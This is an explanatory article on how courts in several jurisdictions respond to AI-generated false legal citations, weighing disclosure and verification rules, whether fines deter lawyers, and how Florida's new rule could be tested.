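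On June 1, 2026, New York's state courts took a different approach with a rule that allows AI and doesn't require disclosure. The rule comes with a model provision requiring lawyers to review each document carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Individual judges can adopt that provision, write their own or add nothing, according to the New York State Bar Association. A lawyer's obligations may therefore differ from one judge to another.

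In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This has the advantage of covering human mistakes too, and nobody has to decide what counts as AI. It's less clear whether a real case that doesn't support the argument counts as "accurately cited".

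Some judges have issued guidance that restates the existing duty without adding a new one. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), a magistrate judge's guidelines from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, explains that Rule 11 governs every filing, including those by people without lawyers. A newcomer is more likely to read guidance like this than the rule itself.

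England has relied mainly on lawyers' existing duties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court warned that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It listed possible responses, ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that guidance alone wasn't enough and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

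Canada has gone further in requiring formal declarations. The Federal Court requires parties to declare when a document prepared for a case contains content that AI created, but not when AI only suggested changes to something a person wrote. Ontario's civil rules require a certificate that every authority listed in a factum (written argument) is authentic. Like Florida's rule, Ontario's applies whether or not anyone used AI. Canadians can usually check an authority's authenticity for free on CanLII.

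### Do penalties deter people?

A penalty deters a lawyer only if the lawyer knows about the risk and expects it to outweigh the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer values their time at $300 an hour and needs ten minutes to check each of 20 citations. Checking them all costs $1,000. If the only risk is a $2,500 fine, a lawyer who cares only about money would check if the chance of paying it were above 40%. If getting caught would cost $50,000 in fees and lost clients, the break-even chance would fall to 2%.

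The chance of detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. That chance can be high for a brief. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants pointed out false citations five days after the plaintiffs filed them. The chance is probably much lower for a complaint, because its citations often go unchecked, so a larger fine might do little to deter false citations in complaints.

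Fines also can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he had never imagined ChatGPT could invent a case. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance after years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. For lawyers, publicity about a case may therefore do more good than the penalty itself, but it is less likely to reach someone suing for the first time.

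Courts have doubted that their efforts are working. Elrod called false citations a problem that is "getting worse—not better", and noted that Charlotin had by then listed 239 US cases involving lawyers. Even large, well-resourced firms have made the mistake. Calvert describes an apology that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, sent to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 over a filing with invented citations.

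Published rulings can't show what share of people change their behavior after a warning, because a person who starts checking citations doesn't appear in another ruling about false ones. Repeat offenders such as Feldman are therefore a misleading sample for judging whether warnings work.

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026 while sanctions got tougher, but that doesn't prove that penalties work. Better models, or judges writing about fewer of the errors they find, could also explain the fall.

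Florida's new rule allows a better test. Researchers could randomly sample briefs and complaints filed there before and after the rule took effect, and do the same in a state that made no change. They would check every citation, including whether real cases support the points they are cited for. If false citations fell more in Florida, the rule would be a likely reason, because better AI models would have become available in both states at the same time. Separate results for lawyers and self-represented people would show whether the rule also affected self-represented people, who are the least likely to know about it.
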